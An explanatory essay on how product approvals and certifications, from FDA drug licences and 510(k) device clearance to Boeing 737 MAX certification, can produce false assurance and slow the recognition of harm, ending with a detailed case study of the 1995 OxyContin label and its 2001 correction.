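# When official approval becomes false assurance and slows recognition of harm

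## What an official approval states, and who gives it

An official approval is a decision by a public authority, or by a body acting with its authority, that a company may sell a product or that people may use it. New medicines, airliners, many medical devices and some food ingredients need one almost everywhere. The approving body decides only whether the available evidence shows that the product meets a particular standard for a particular use at the time. Most people who rely on an approval see only a word on a label or a certificate in a file, and may take it to mean that somebody has found the product safe without qualification.

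An approval becomes a false assurance when people trust it more than its evidence supports and, as a result, watch less carefully for harm. The painkiller OxyContin, the cladding on London's Grenfell Tower and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner all had an approval or a certificate before the deaths that made them notorious. Governments have now begun to test AI systems before release, so the same problem is arising with products that can change within weeks.

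Certification, which differs slightly from approval, is a statement by a public or private assessor that a product meets a named standard. In practice the two overlap, because the law often requires a certificate before a product can be sold. When a private assessor issues that certificate, it is in effect giving the approval.

### Forms of approval

The most familiar form of official approval is the government licence for a medicine, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants in the United States. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which outside experts wrote at the agency's request, explains that the FDA must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the proposed use, that the labelling is truthful, and that the manufacturing methods are adequate. The manufacturer runs the trials and the FDA examines the results.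 The proof that the drug works typically comes from one or two well-controlled trials, and the manufacturer does not generally have to show that it is better or safer than drugs already on sale. "Safe" therefore means that the FDA has judged the benefits to outweigh the risks. The agency accepts less safety evidence for a drug against a deadly disease with no good treatment than for one against a mild complaint.

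The words "for the proposed use" limit an approval to its scope, which is the version, use, users and conditions that its evidence covers. A good label records that scope. In a 2009 guideline on the official product summary that doctors consult, the European Commission tells companies to state when they have studied a drug's interactions only in adults. If the regulator has let a drug onto the market early, on incomplete data, the summary must carry a notice that "further evidence on this medicinal product is awaited". The Commission also tells companies to leave out phrases such as "well tolerated". A statement that the approver accepts for the official labelling or certificate is a label claim, and it has an authority that the company's own advertising lacks.

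Aircraft need a type certificate for the design, a production approval for manufacture, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. In August 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued an amended type certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX-7, which it said confirms that the aircraft "complies with all applicable design and safety requirements". The FAA does not do all the checking itself. Federal law lets it delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private parties, as it explains in *Delegated Organizations*. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule behind the present system, the agency's predecessor began appointing individual designees in the 1940s. It extended delegation to companies in the 1950s because the aircraft industry was growing faster than the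 agency's resources. A second reason for delegating, which still applies, is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best.

Today a unit inside Boeing acts on the FAA's behalf. Under the FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*, such a unit may manage a certification programme and make the findings that support a type certificate, but may not issue the type certificate itself. It may issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA took that power away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality. In July 2026 it announced that it was giving the power back for all new aircraft of both types. Boeing and the FAA had by then been issuing certificates in alternating weeks, and the FAA had seen comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. For the MAX-7 design, the FAA says that it performed or directly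 reviewed "significant work" on flight controls, crew alerting and other critical areas, but it is unclear from that wording how much of the rest it delegated.

With many other products the assessor is a private firm that the applicant chooses and pays. Makers of building products such as cladding panels commonly get their certificates in this way. So do makers of medical devices in Europe, where the CE mark is the condition of sale and, for riskier devices, a manufacturer obtains it through a "notified body". Insurance Journal reported in February 2012 that there were some 70 to 80 of these bodies, most of them private companies and a few with only one or two employees. European cardiology researchers had found that manufacturers could shop around for the least troublesome one. (The EU has since tightened the rules.)

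The same article described who had checked what at Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants suspected of fraud. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the manufacturing process and relied on the company to disclose any change in its silicone. One French laboratory ran mechanical tests, and another tested the contents for toxicity. The body that accredited the laboratories said it could not guarantee their results. Each check was limited in scope, so a company could hope to escape detection if it changed its silicone and hid the purchases, as the founder told police his had done.

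Many medical devices reach the US market through a comparison with an older product. The FDA requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest devices, such as mechanical heart valves. Manufacturers of most moderate-risk devices can instead seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. KFF Health News reported about 3,000 clearances a year, compared with about 30 full approvals, in *Deep Flaws in FDA Oversight of Medical Devices, and Patient Harm, Exposed*. A device can qualify even if the older product has been recalled. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that the route was "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices". The FDA continues to defend it. The comparison has some merit when the change is small and the older device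 has a long, clean record, because no new trial could provide the same kind of evidence. But it leaves unanswered whatever was unknown about the older device, and small differences can add up over several generations.

Under self-declaration, no outside body approves a product before it is sold. A company that sells dietary supplements in the United States is responsible for their safety and often does not have to notify the FDA. A food manufacturer may conclude, based on expert opinion, that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe", and does not have to report that conclusion to the agency.

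These forms can look alike to shoppers, and sellers can benefit from the confusion. Most device factories must register with the FDA. Registration is an administrative step, but some sellers advertise their products as "FDA registered" or "FDA certified". The FDA warns consumers that these terms may be meant to mislead them. The law firm Goodwin points out in *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) that US rules forbid companies from presenting registration as approval, and that even "cleared" and "approved" are not interchangeable.

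In some hazardous industries, such as offshore oil and nuclear power, the operator must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The regulator then judges the argument as well as the test results.

### Harms that trials miss

Even the strictest of these routes relies on observing a limited number of people for a limited time. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) says that when patients will take a drug for months or years for a condition that is not life-threatening, the safety evidence usually covers 1,500 people who have taken it. Of these, 300 to 600 took it for six months and 100 for a year. The agency also says that no database before approval can be large enough to detect every safety problem that might appear once the whole population has access to the drug.

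A piece of arithmetic known as the rule of three shows how much room is left. Suppose a drug injures a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that one person escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n people in a trial escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a trial in which nobody was injured, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

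(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So p ≈ 3/n.

With no cases among 3,000 people, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million people taking the drug would suffer about a thousand injuries, even though the trial found none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons when keyhole surgery was growing rapidly and some were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for groups of more than 30. The European Commission applies the rule to drug labels. If doctors report a reaction that never appeared among 3,600 people in trials and studies, the upper limit for its rate is 1 in 1,200, and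 the company should list it as "rare", a category that runs from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000.

With the FDA's customary numbers, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 500 for a harm that appears soon after people start the drug. The limit is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 for a harm that takes six months to appear, and about 3 in 100 for one that takes a year. The trials can't set a limit for a harm that takes five years. Devices may be reviewed on less evidence. KFF Health News describes an insulin pump, the MiniMed 670G, that went through the FDA's most stringent device review in 2016 after a trial on 123 patients with "no serious adverse events". By the same rule, the upper limit for a serious harm is about 1 in 41 (3 divided by 123).

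The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed every case, which can make a trial look more reassuring than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from 2007, advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. Companies generally choose the size of a trial to establish the benefit, and FDA statisticians say in slides on premarketing risk that trials typically lack the statistical power to evaluate risks. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of a 1-in-10,000 harm, a company would need about 30,000 participants. If the harm were a heart attack, one case among 30,000 adults would not suggest that the treatment had caused it.

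All of this can be improved with money and time, up to a point. Misuse is different, because trial participants take the product under supervision as the protocol directs, and a larger trial of the same kind would only add more people doing so. Brillient Corporation's experts note that many drugs can be assessed adequately from trials and from use according to the label, but that opioid painkillers have important effects that neither reflects. An approval can be sound on its own terms and still contain very little about these effects, some of which fall on people who were never patients.

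### After approval

Regulators know this and rely on a second stage, post-market surveillance, which is the collection and analysis of evidence about a product after it is in use. The basic evidence is the incident report (for medicines, the adverse event report), in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes something that went wrong. Analysts search the reports for a safety signal, which the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on drug monitoring defines as a concern about more adverse events than expected with the product's use. A single well-documented case can be enough, particularly if the event hardly ever happens without the drug or came back when the patient took the drug again.

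Incident reports are a good way to raise a suspicion of harm but a poor way to measure how often it occurs. Nobody knows what share of incidents people report, so the European Commission does not let companies calculate a side effect's frequency from reports. Reports can also be late. American device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, but KFF Health News found that the FDA received about a tenth of reports more than a year after the event.

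To measure a rate, regulators need a study, which they can require as a condition of approval or afterwards, though these studies have limits too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that regulators required of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, the number they could feasibly enrol in two years. Even if none of those patients had a liver injury, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 417, by the rule of three. The researchers expected some liver injuries regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken it. Registries instead record how every implant or device of a given type performs over the years. Australia and about a dozen other countries keep them, and they have helped identify weak products, including a brand of artificial knee, years before a major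 recall.

A regulator's responses to evidence of a problem range from mild to severe. It can add a warning to the label or narrow the approved use, and write to doctors about the change. It can restrict supply, for instance to hospitals or to prescribers with special training. A suspension temporarily stops sale or use while the authority examines the evidence. Australia's health authority suspended use of one Medtronic ventilator for six months, until the company had trained hospital staff and made other improvements. A revocation formally ends the approval, under legal powers that differ between fields. A recall removes or repairs units that people already have. Medtronic began recalling the MiniMed pump in November 2019, after logging more than 74,000 complaints about a ring that holds the insulin reservoir in place.

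When a drug leaves the American market, the FDA usually does not withdraw its approval, according to Brillient Corporation. Instead, the manufacturer stops selling the drug, sometimes at the FDA's request and sometimes for commercial reasons.

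## What makes an approval a false assurance

Everybody who uses an approved product trusts the approval to some degree, and mostly they should, because they can't check everything themselves. A doctor, for example, can't rerun the trials of every drug she prescribes. Trust becomes a problem only past a certain point, and a useful definition of false assurance has to identify that point.

An approval creates false assurance when people trust it too much and therefore watch less carefully for harm. They trust it too much if they are more confident than they would be if they knew exactly what the approver examined and found. Suppose a doctor with that knowledge would put the chance of a serious hidden harm from a drug at 5%. A doctor who puts it at 1% because the drug is approved, and therefore stops asking patients about new symptoms, has a false assurance. A doctor who puts it at 5% and asks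 fewer questions than she would about an untested drug does not, because the evidence justifies her watching less.

On this definition, an approval gives false assurance to a particular person about a particular risk, so the same certificate can mislead a hospital about one danger and inform it well about another. The assurance can be false even if nobody is hurt, because a doctor who stopped asking about a drug that turns out to be harmless was only lucky.

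Risk laundering concerns responsibility more than belief. It happens when approval of a product leads people to stop treating a risk as anyone's to watch, although nobody has reduced it. Laundered money is the same money, but people no longer question its origin. Before the approval, the manufacturer is responsible for any unanswered safety question. Afterwards, even if nobody planned it, the manufacturer can point to the approval, the approver to the limits of its scope, and the buyer to the certificate.

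The nearest term in AI research is "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. The paper examines software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse complex DNA samples. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must run its own tests, partly to establish the range of samples on which the software performs acceptably. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests. Jin and colleagues read five published test reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant, yet none used the errors observed to set limits on the software's use. The standard's requirements to "address" or "consider" various matters let laboratories comply with little or no testing.

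Laboratories cite compliance with standards to persuade judges that their results are reliable, and the court in *U.S. v. Anderson* counted one program's compliance in favour of admitting its results. If a judge looks no further than compliance, no one is left to ask which samples the software gets wrong. But the courts in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* did look further, and excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had tested.

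### Failures that look similar

An approval can be wrong without being a false assurance. An approver might misread a trial and license a drug that it should have refused. If doctors treat the licence as a judgement that could be wrong and report what they see, the mistake comes to light about as fast as anyone could hope.

Fraud on the approver is different, because the approver may have judged correctly on the evidence it had, even though the applicant had faked or withheld some of it. A French breast-implant maker deceived its certifier in this way, and its founder told police that he had hidden purchases of silicone. But fraud can lead to false assurance. A surgeon who assumed that the certifier had been testing the silicone all along would have had less reason to wonder about a run of ruptures.

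Some harms are too rare to be found before approval. Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* gives the example of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that left the market quickly after two cases of PML, an unexpected and often fatal brain infection. The trials had not revealed the danger, but people were still watching for harms and acted on very little evidence. The drug returned once researchers had identified risk factors for PML, and then new cases appeared among patients in the low-risk group.

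Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk because they feel protected, as when a driver goes faster because she is wearing a seat belt. She may be right about how well the belt works, but driving faster offsets some of its protection. False assurance requires a mistaken belief but not riskier behaviour. For example, a nurse may give the same dose in the same way and merely stop writing down that the patient was dizzy. The two can occur together. A doctor who prescribes an approved drug more freely and also stops looking for harm will cause more of it and be less likely to notice.

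Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Certification could have that effect on a manufacturer, since a firm that expects its certificate to protect it from blame has less to gain from further tests. Better information would not fix this incentive, because the firm may already know how thin the evidence is.

A company can produce publicity that imitates safety work without an outside approver, by publishing a set of principles or announcing that it has audited itself. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, warns that heavy reliance on internal audits could lead to claims of compliance that outsiders can't verify, and so to more harm and less oversight. These effects resemble those of false assurance, but people can learn to discount a firm's praise of itself, while they have less reason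 to discount an approval that comes from someone else.

*Ethical Assurance* (2021) proposes that developers write out a structured argument for their ethical claims, and considers whether such arguments might become a cover for bad projects. It argues that gaps in an argument are more likely to be exposed if it is open to criticism. This seems right, provided that someone with a motive to find the gaps reads the argument.

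### Hard cases

A sound assessment can still produce false assurance if its audience misreads it. HireVue, which sells AI for screening job applicants, hired Cathy O'Neil's consultancy to audit its systems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), drawing on an article in The Markup, reports that the audit dealt with one narrow use and that HireVue presented it as a much more general vindication. If employers relaxed their own checks as a result, they had a false assurance, even if the audit was impeccable. The assessor may have done nothing wrong in such a case, since the definition covers what people believe and do, not who is to blame. Whether the assessor is to blame presumably depends on how easily it could have foreseen the misreading.

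The reverse case is a poor approval that nobody trusts. Suppose everyone in a trade knows that any applicant can buy a certain certificate. However worthless it is, the certificate creates no false assurance, because it raises nobody's confidence. But an inspector or insurer could still accept it and close the file, and the risk would then be treated as cleared. People do act as if they rely on documents they don't believe, and a reform that corrected only beliefs would not prevent this.

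Distrust can be mistaken too. *Physicians’ Trust in the FDA’s Use of Product-Specific Pathways* cites a 2009 survey in which about half of physicians were concerned about generic drugs, and reports a later survey that found wide confidence in the FDA's review of them. If the evidence justified that confidence, the change was a correction, so rising trust is not in itself a sign of trouble. The later survey also shows that it is hard to judge how watchful people are from what they say. Most physicians in it wanted additional safety tests, even where there was no physiological reason for them, but many said they would be comfortable prescribing the drugs without those tests.

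Some people have far too much confidence in an approval but would not have noticed harm without it either. A shopper who wrongly believes that the FDA has vetted her vitamins may waste her money, but the belief has not made her less watchful if she never watched for harm. Most surveys on this subject measure only belief, so they can establish that people are overconfident but not that they became less watchful, which the definition also requires.

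### The argument for delay

The claim that approvals slow the recognition of harm needs four premises:

1. An approval rests on limited evidence.
2. Its audience infers more than that evidence supports.
3. The inference reduces the reporting of harm and raises the bar for believing a warning.
4. The surveillance that comes with approval does not make up the loss.

If all of them hold, people recognise harm later than they need to.

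Hardly anyone disputes that the evidence behind an approval is limited. The National Academy of Medicine's *FDA and the Media* describes approval studies as "typically short and small", and the rule of three can be used to estimate what they might miss. The objection in principle is that all knowledge rests on limited evidence, which may still be enough. It usually is enough for a generic copy of a drug that millions of people have taken for twenty years. Limited evidence therefore means that something may remain to be found, but how much varies greatly between products.

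The evidence that people infer too much from approval is fairly good, at least for American medicines. In a trial reported by American Medical News (2011), 39% of participants believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The FDA later surveyed 1,744 adults, and *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 42.9% could not accurately say that approved drugs may cause harm.

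Professionals know the basics better but still overestimate what approval means. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% of respondents knew that approval typically means that benefits outweigh harms, but 83% wrongly thought it requires clinically or statistically significant results. Only about one in ten of the pharmacists approached took part. The FDA can call a drug a "breakthrough" on preliminary evidence to speed its development. Yet 77% of 683 physicians thought the word meant that high-quality evidence had shown the drug to be more effective than current treatment, according to OncLive's *Dhruva Details How Physicians Can Learn More About the FDA Approval Process* (2024). Many doctors seem aware of the gaps in their knowledge. Of the 509 physicians in UCSF Health's *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process*, 41%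 claimed at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, and 17% of how it approves devices.

Disclaimers don't necessarily prevent false assurance. *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences* (Craven, 2026) describes a survey of 1,597 cancer patients about a hypothetical drug. They read that the drug was "conditionally approved", that it lacked full approval, and that the FDA might withdraw the conditional approval at short notice. This disclaimer explained the drug's legal status but not how much it had been tested, and 51.6% of the patients believed that it had gone through extensive safety testing. Only 12.6% believed that it had not.

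The misreading is common, but explanations of the evidence itself have done better at reducing it. In the 2011 trial, a 37-word explanation about the safety of new drugs led 19% more people to correctly choose a heartburn drug with a longer track record. Avi Cherla found that people's decisions changed by 14.6 percentage points when they learned that a drug's approval rested on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

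A more serious objection is that the inference may be reasonable. The best work on this concerns the labelling of fake news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to headlines without a warning when fact-checkers put warnings on some false ones. Its model uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In a simple version, let c be the chance that fact-checkers have examined a headline, and e the chance that they err when they do. A true headline then escapes a warning with probability 1 − ce, and a false one with probability 1 − c(1 − e). If the checkers are right more than half the time, true headlines escape more often, so a reader should trust a headline somewhat more for having no warning.

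Warnings on some false headlines can make people trust the unmarked ones more. In an experiment with 5,271 participants, a discreet "disputed" tag raised the perceived accuracy of untagged false headlines only slightly, from 0.220 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, with 1,568 participants, researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants were willing to share 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% when there were no stamps at all, even though the researchers had told them that an unstamped headline might be unchecked. When verified headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

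David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational". The design of the second experiment supports this. Half of all the headlines were true, but among the 20 unstamped headlines that each participant in the warning group saw, 16 were true. Participants who trusted the unstamped headlines more were right to do so, but they also became more willing to share the four false ones.

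The same could happen with a medicine. A doctor reads a label with a dozen warnings, none of them about the heart, and concludes that the heart is probably safe. If the approver looked into the heart, this is good reasoning. If nobody did, the doctor has overestimated c, and Bayes' rule will give her too much confidence that the heart is safe. The objection therefore narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. The excess confidence comes from overestimating what the approver checked. In the "disputed" experiment, 21.5% of the participants who were asked thought that untagged headlines had passed a check.

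People can also be wrong about what was checked. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people news posts in which some AI-generated images were labelled. The labels indicated only how an image was made, but they made people less inclined to believe false claims with AI-generated images and more inclined to believe false claims with human-made ones. This finding may not carry over to hospitals, because misjudging a headline does the reader little harm, while a doctor has more reason to find out what the approver checked.

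The premise about reporting has weaker support. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health workers fail to report side effects. In 30 of them, the reasons included "complacency", the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market and that their serious reactions are already well documented. This is very close to false assurance. But ignorance, for instance of what to report and how, came up in 56 studies, and lethargy in 55. Most of the studies were cross-sectional surveys, and people do not always know why they fail to do something.

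Complacency about approved drugs probably suppresses some reports of adverse reactions, but it is one cause among several and not the largest. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, only 13 of 210 pharmacists blamed underreporting on the belief that companies document all reactions before marketing, while about two-thirds blamed a lack of forms. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites research in which serious, unknown reactions to a new drug were the most likely to be reported, at 81.1%. If doctors are most alert to new drugs, they are most alert where the evidence behind an approval is thinnest, which is the opposite of what false assurance would produce.

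An approval makes people more confident that a product is safe, so by probability alone they need more evidence to believe a warning. They should need more when that confidence is warranted, since a regulator that abandoned a well-tested drug at the first complaint would also do harm. Only the part of the delay that comes from excess confidence counts against approvals.

Approval usually brings surveillance, including reporting duties, follow-up studies and powers of recall, while an unapproved product may have nobody collecting reports at all. Approval could therefore add more watchfulness than it takes away, and only data on how quickly people discover harms can settle whether it does. In principle, surveillance makes up for the lost watchfulness only if, like an implant registry, it doesn't depend on the people who have stopped watching. Voluntary reporting can't make up for it because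 it depends on them entirely.

Approval can also make the missing evidence harder to collect. In the survey Craven describes, 55.8% of patients said they would be likely to join a trial if no treatment existed, but 37.1% said so if a conditionally approved drug was available.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how the delay builds up. Suppose that a regulator receives reports of a possible harm, that each report is three times likelier if the product really is harmful, and that the regulator acts once it thinks harm at least 50% likely. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds of harm by 3, so after n independent reports:

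odds after n reports = starting odds × 3ⁿ

The regulator acts when the odds reach 1. A starting belief of 20% gives odds of 0.25, which two reports raise to 2.25. A starting belief of 5% gives odds of about 0.053, which three reports raise to 1.42. A starting belief of 1% gives odds of about 0.010, which four reports raise only to 0.82, so the regulator waits for a fifth.

The number of injuries behind those reports depends on what share of injuries people report. Suppose people report 10% of injuries where there is no approval or where trust is warranted, and 5% where trust is excessive.

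| Situation | Starting belief in harm | Reports needed | Share of harmful events reported | Harmful events before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 20% | 2 | 10% | about 20 |
| Approval, warranted trust | 5% | 3 | 10% | about 30 |
| Approval, excess trust | 1% | 5 | 5% | about 100 |

The increase from 20 to 30 is warranted delay that comes from taking good evidence seriously, and the rest of the increase, from 30 to 100, is false assurance. Excess belief alone would have raised the figure from 30 to 50, and under-reporting alone would have raised it to 60, but together they raise it to 100 because their effects multiply.

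The reporting rates are invented but not outlandish. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies, found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Halving the rate probably overstates the effect of excess trust. In the studies that mentioned complacency, an average of 28.6% of respondents said it affected their reporting. If all of them stopped reporting, and would otherwise have reported as often as their colleagues, the rate would fall from 10% to about 7%, and the regulator would act after about 70 events instead of the 100 needed at the halved rate.

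The quality of the reports also matters a great deal. If each report were ten times as likely when the product was harmful, two would be enough from a starting belief of either 5% or 1%, so the excess confidence would not raise the number of reports needed. Action would still come after 40 events instead of 20, because fewer events would be reported. Tysabri was perhaps such a case, since two cases of a rare and distinctive infection are hard to explain away. False assurance should do most damage when the harm looks like something that happens to people anyway, such as a heart attack or a fall.

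A regulator can also act sooner, such as at 20% belief. It would then need two reports (about 20 events) with warranted trust and three reports (about 60 events) with excess trust.

The most doubtful number in the table is the 10% reporting rate for a product with no approval, because there may be no forms, no duty to report and no office to receive the reports. If people reported only 2% of injuries, the regulator would get its two reports after about 100 injuries, the same number as with excess trust.

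## Approved labels that say more than was shown

Regulators can also create excess trust in an approval when their official wording goes further than the evidence. The best-documented example is the first label of OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. When the FDA approved the drug in December 1995, it accepted a sentence suggesting that the tablet's design made abuse less likely. No clinical study had shown this, and the sentence stayed on the label for five and a half years.

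### The 1995 label

Purdue Pharma, OxyContin's manufacturer, based its application on trials showing that the drug, taken every twelve hours, was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six. Purdue did not claim that OxyContin was safer, and had no clinical studies showing that it was less addictive or less likely to be abused. These details come from the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that a Purdue company accepted in 2007, when it pleaded guilty in federal court to misbranding the drug.

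The FDA's internal reviews, from October 1995, were clear about the limits of the evidence. The safety review includes the comment "I would not allow a 'better' claim." The effectiveness review found no significant advantage except less frequent dosing, and advised care "to limit competitive promotion". Seven weeks later the FDA approved a label with a sentence to the effect that slow absorption of the kind OxyContin offers "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". (Abuse liability is a drug's potential for abuse.)

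The sentence is cautious, reporting only a belief about delayed absorption in general. But a doctor could not tell from it who held the belief or why, and would naturally assume that the FDA had good reasons. The same label described OxyContin as having an abuse liability similar to morphine's, which is hard to reconcile with the reassurance.

Even careful readers repeated the label's claim without its hedge. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated OxyContin a few years later. One passage of its report, *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), correctly presents the claim as a belief, but the summary of results describes the label as "stating that OxyContin had a lower potential for abuse than other oxycodone products".

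The FDA explains in a timeline of its opioid decisions that it expected slow absorption to deprive users of the immediate "rush" that encourages abuse. It relied partly on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine tablet, which doctors had used since 1987 "without significant reports of abuse and misuse". It also had no evidence that people would crush the tablets and swallow or snort them on a large scale. FDA officials told GAO that the label's wording was "unfortunate" but reflected what was known at the time.

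The hypothesis was reasonable, since people who abuse drugs tend to prefer fast-acting ones. But the delay depended on the tablet staying intact, and the label itself carried a warning that crushing it could release a toxic dose. Anyone looking for a high therefore had a reason to crush it. Each tablet also held more oxycodone than an ordinary one, because it had to last twelve hours.

The comparison with MS Contin was weaker than it looked. In its early years Purdue had promoted MS Contin for cancer pain, but it promoted OxyContin for arthritis, injuries and other common conditions from the start. It spent roughly 6 to 12 times as much on promoting OxyContin in its first six years as it had on MS Contin. A lack of reports is also reassuring only if someone would have made them. GAO found that the government's drug-abuse databases generally did not identify brands, and that the main one could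 not produce estimates for rural areas. Older oxycodone brands such as Percocet had long been among the prescription drugs most often diverted to illegal use in Appalachia, where some of the first reports of OxyContin abuse appeared.

It is also unclear how much the FDA foresaw, because two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to the agency's timeline, the original labelling warned that crushing a tablet and injecting it could be lethal. But according to GAO, the agency had not recognised that dissolving and injecting the drug would defeat the slow release.

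Whether the FDA was to blame is a separate question from whether it made a mistake. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* (Bavli, 2023) defines a public health error as a decision with substantially worse consequences for health than an available alternative, whether or not the officials were culpable. The FDA's alternative here was simply to approve the same drug for the same patients and leave the sentence out.

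### What Purdue's sales staff added

Sales of OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000, according to Brillient Corporation. GAO's figures are slightly lower, at about $45 million and $982 million. According to the FDA, the number of people who admitted to using OxyContin non-medically rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003.

The label sentence helped Purdue address doctors' worries about addiction, which the company already knew about. In early 1995 it had commissioned focus groups with forty doctors, and some had raised the concern. One comment was that the drug's "biggest negative" was its abuse potential. According to the Agreed Statement, Purdue supervisors later instructed sales representatives to use the label sentence to promote the drug. When the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) complained that Purdue had minimised the risk of abuse,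 GAO agreed that the company had marketed OxyContin as having a low abuse liability, but pointed out that the claim was based on the FDA-approved label.

Many of the other sales claims had no such basis. Some Purdue staff told doctors that OxyContin did not cause a "buzz", that patients could stop taking it abruptly without withdrawal symptoms, and that doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts. Some said that the oxycodone was hard to extract for injection, although Purdue's own study had found that a drug abuser could extract about 68% of it from a 10 mg tablet. In 1998, Purdue began sending doctors a promotional video with the claim that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients, which the FDA considers unsubstantiated. The rules required Purdue to submit the video to the agency, but it had not done so.

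The FDA did check one claim, but Purdue's staff later made it anyway in sales training. Purdue had wanted to advertise that OxyContin gave "fewer peaks and valleys" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone. The FDA asked Purdue to show the blood levels for both drugs, and Purdue replied in January 1996 that it had deleted the comparison. Nearly three years later, a pharmacist whom Purdue had hired to train its district sales managers made much the same claim, using a graph that did not show the actual trial data. From 1999, some new representatives drew their own versions of the graph during training.

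This was fraud. The US attorney who brought the case told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2007 that Purdue had agreed to pay $600 million, equal to 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. But the fraudulent claims were less separate from the approved label than the guilty plea suggests. Patient Care reported that the FDA's 2007 list of false labelling included the representation that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of the drug". The FDA had approved the same wording, except with "a drug" instead of "the drug". Presumably the offence was using the sentence to sell OxyContin as less addictive without evidence. However, a sceptical doctor who checked the sales representative's claim against the label would have found support for it.

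Nobody can say precisely how much harm the sentence did by itself. The label was the same in every state, so comparing states can reveal the effects of marketing or prescription rules but not of the wording. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (2025) cites research concluding that the introduction and marketing of OxyContin played a leading role in the growth of overdose deaths. The marketing probably caused most of the harm, but the sentence made the marketing more believable and removed one of the few independent ways to check it.

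### The correction of 2001

Treatment centres in one area were seeing patients addicted to OxyContin as early as 1999, and newspapers began reporting on it in 2000. In July 2001 the FDA deleted the sentence about delayed absorption and moved the comparison with morphine into a boxed warning, the strongest warning it can put on a label. The original label had said addiction was rare when doctors used opioids legitimately for pain. The new label added that no data were available to establish how often addiction occurred.

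The FDA also changed the indication, the official statement of what a drug is for. The first label covered moderate to severe pain that called for an opioid "for more than a few days". The new version covered pain that required continuous, around-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time". The FDA regarded this as narrower. But Purdue believed the change had expanded the indication and "created enormous opportunities", according to internal documents quoted by Brillient Corporation, since it applied to any patient with persistent pain of that severity. One passage predicts that such broad labelling "is likely to never again be available" to a new opioid. Purdue Pharma told doctors in *Important Drug Warning* (2001), a letter about the changes, that the new indication "reinforces the appropriate patient population".

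Both readings of the indication are understandable. The FDA had excluded patients who needed a strong painkiller for only a week, but neither version restricted the cause of the pain. Although the agency had removed one unsupported reassurance, the new wording could create another by suggesting that somebody had tested the drug over "an extended period".

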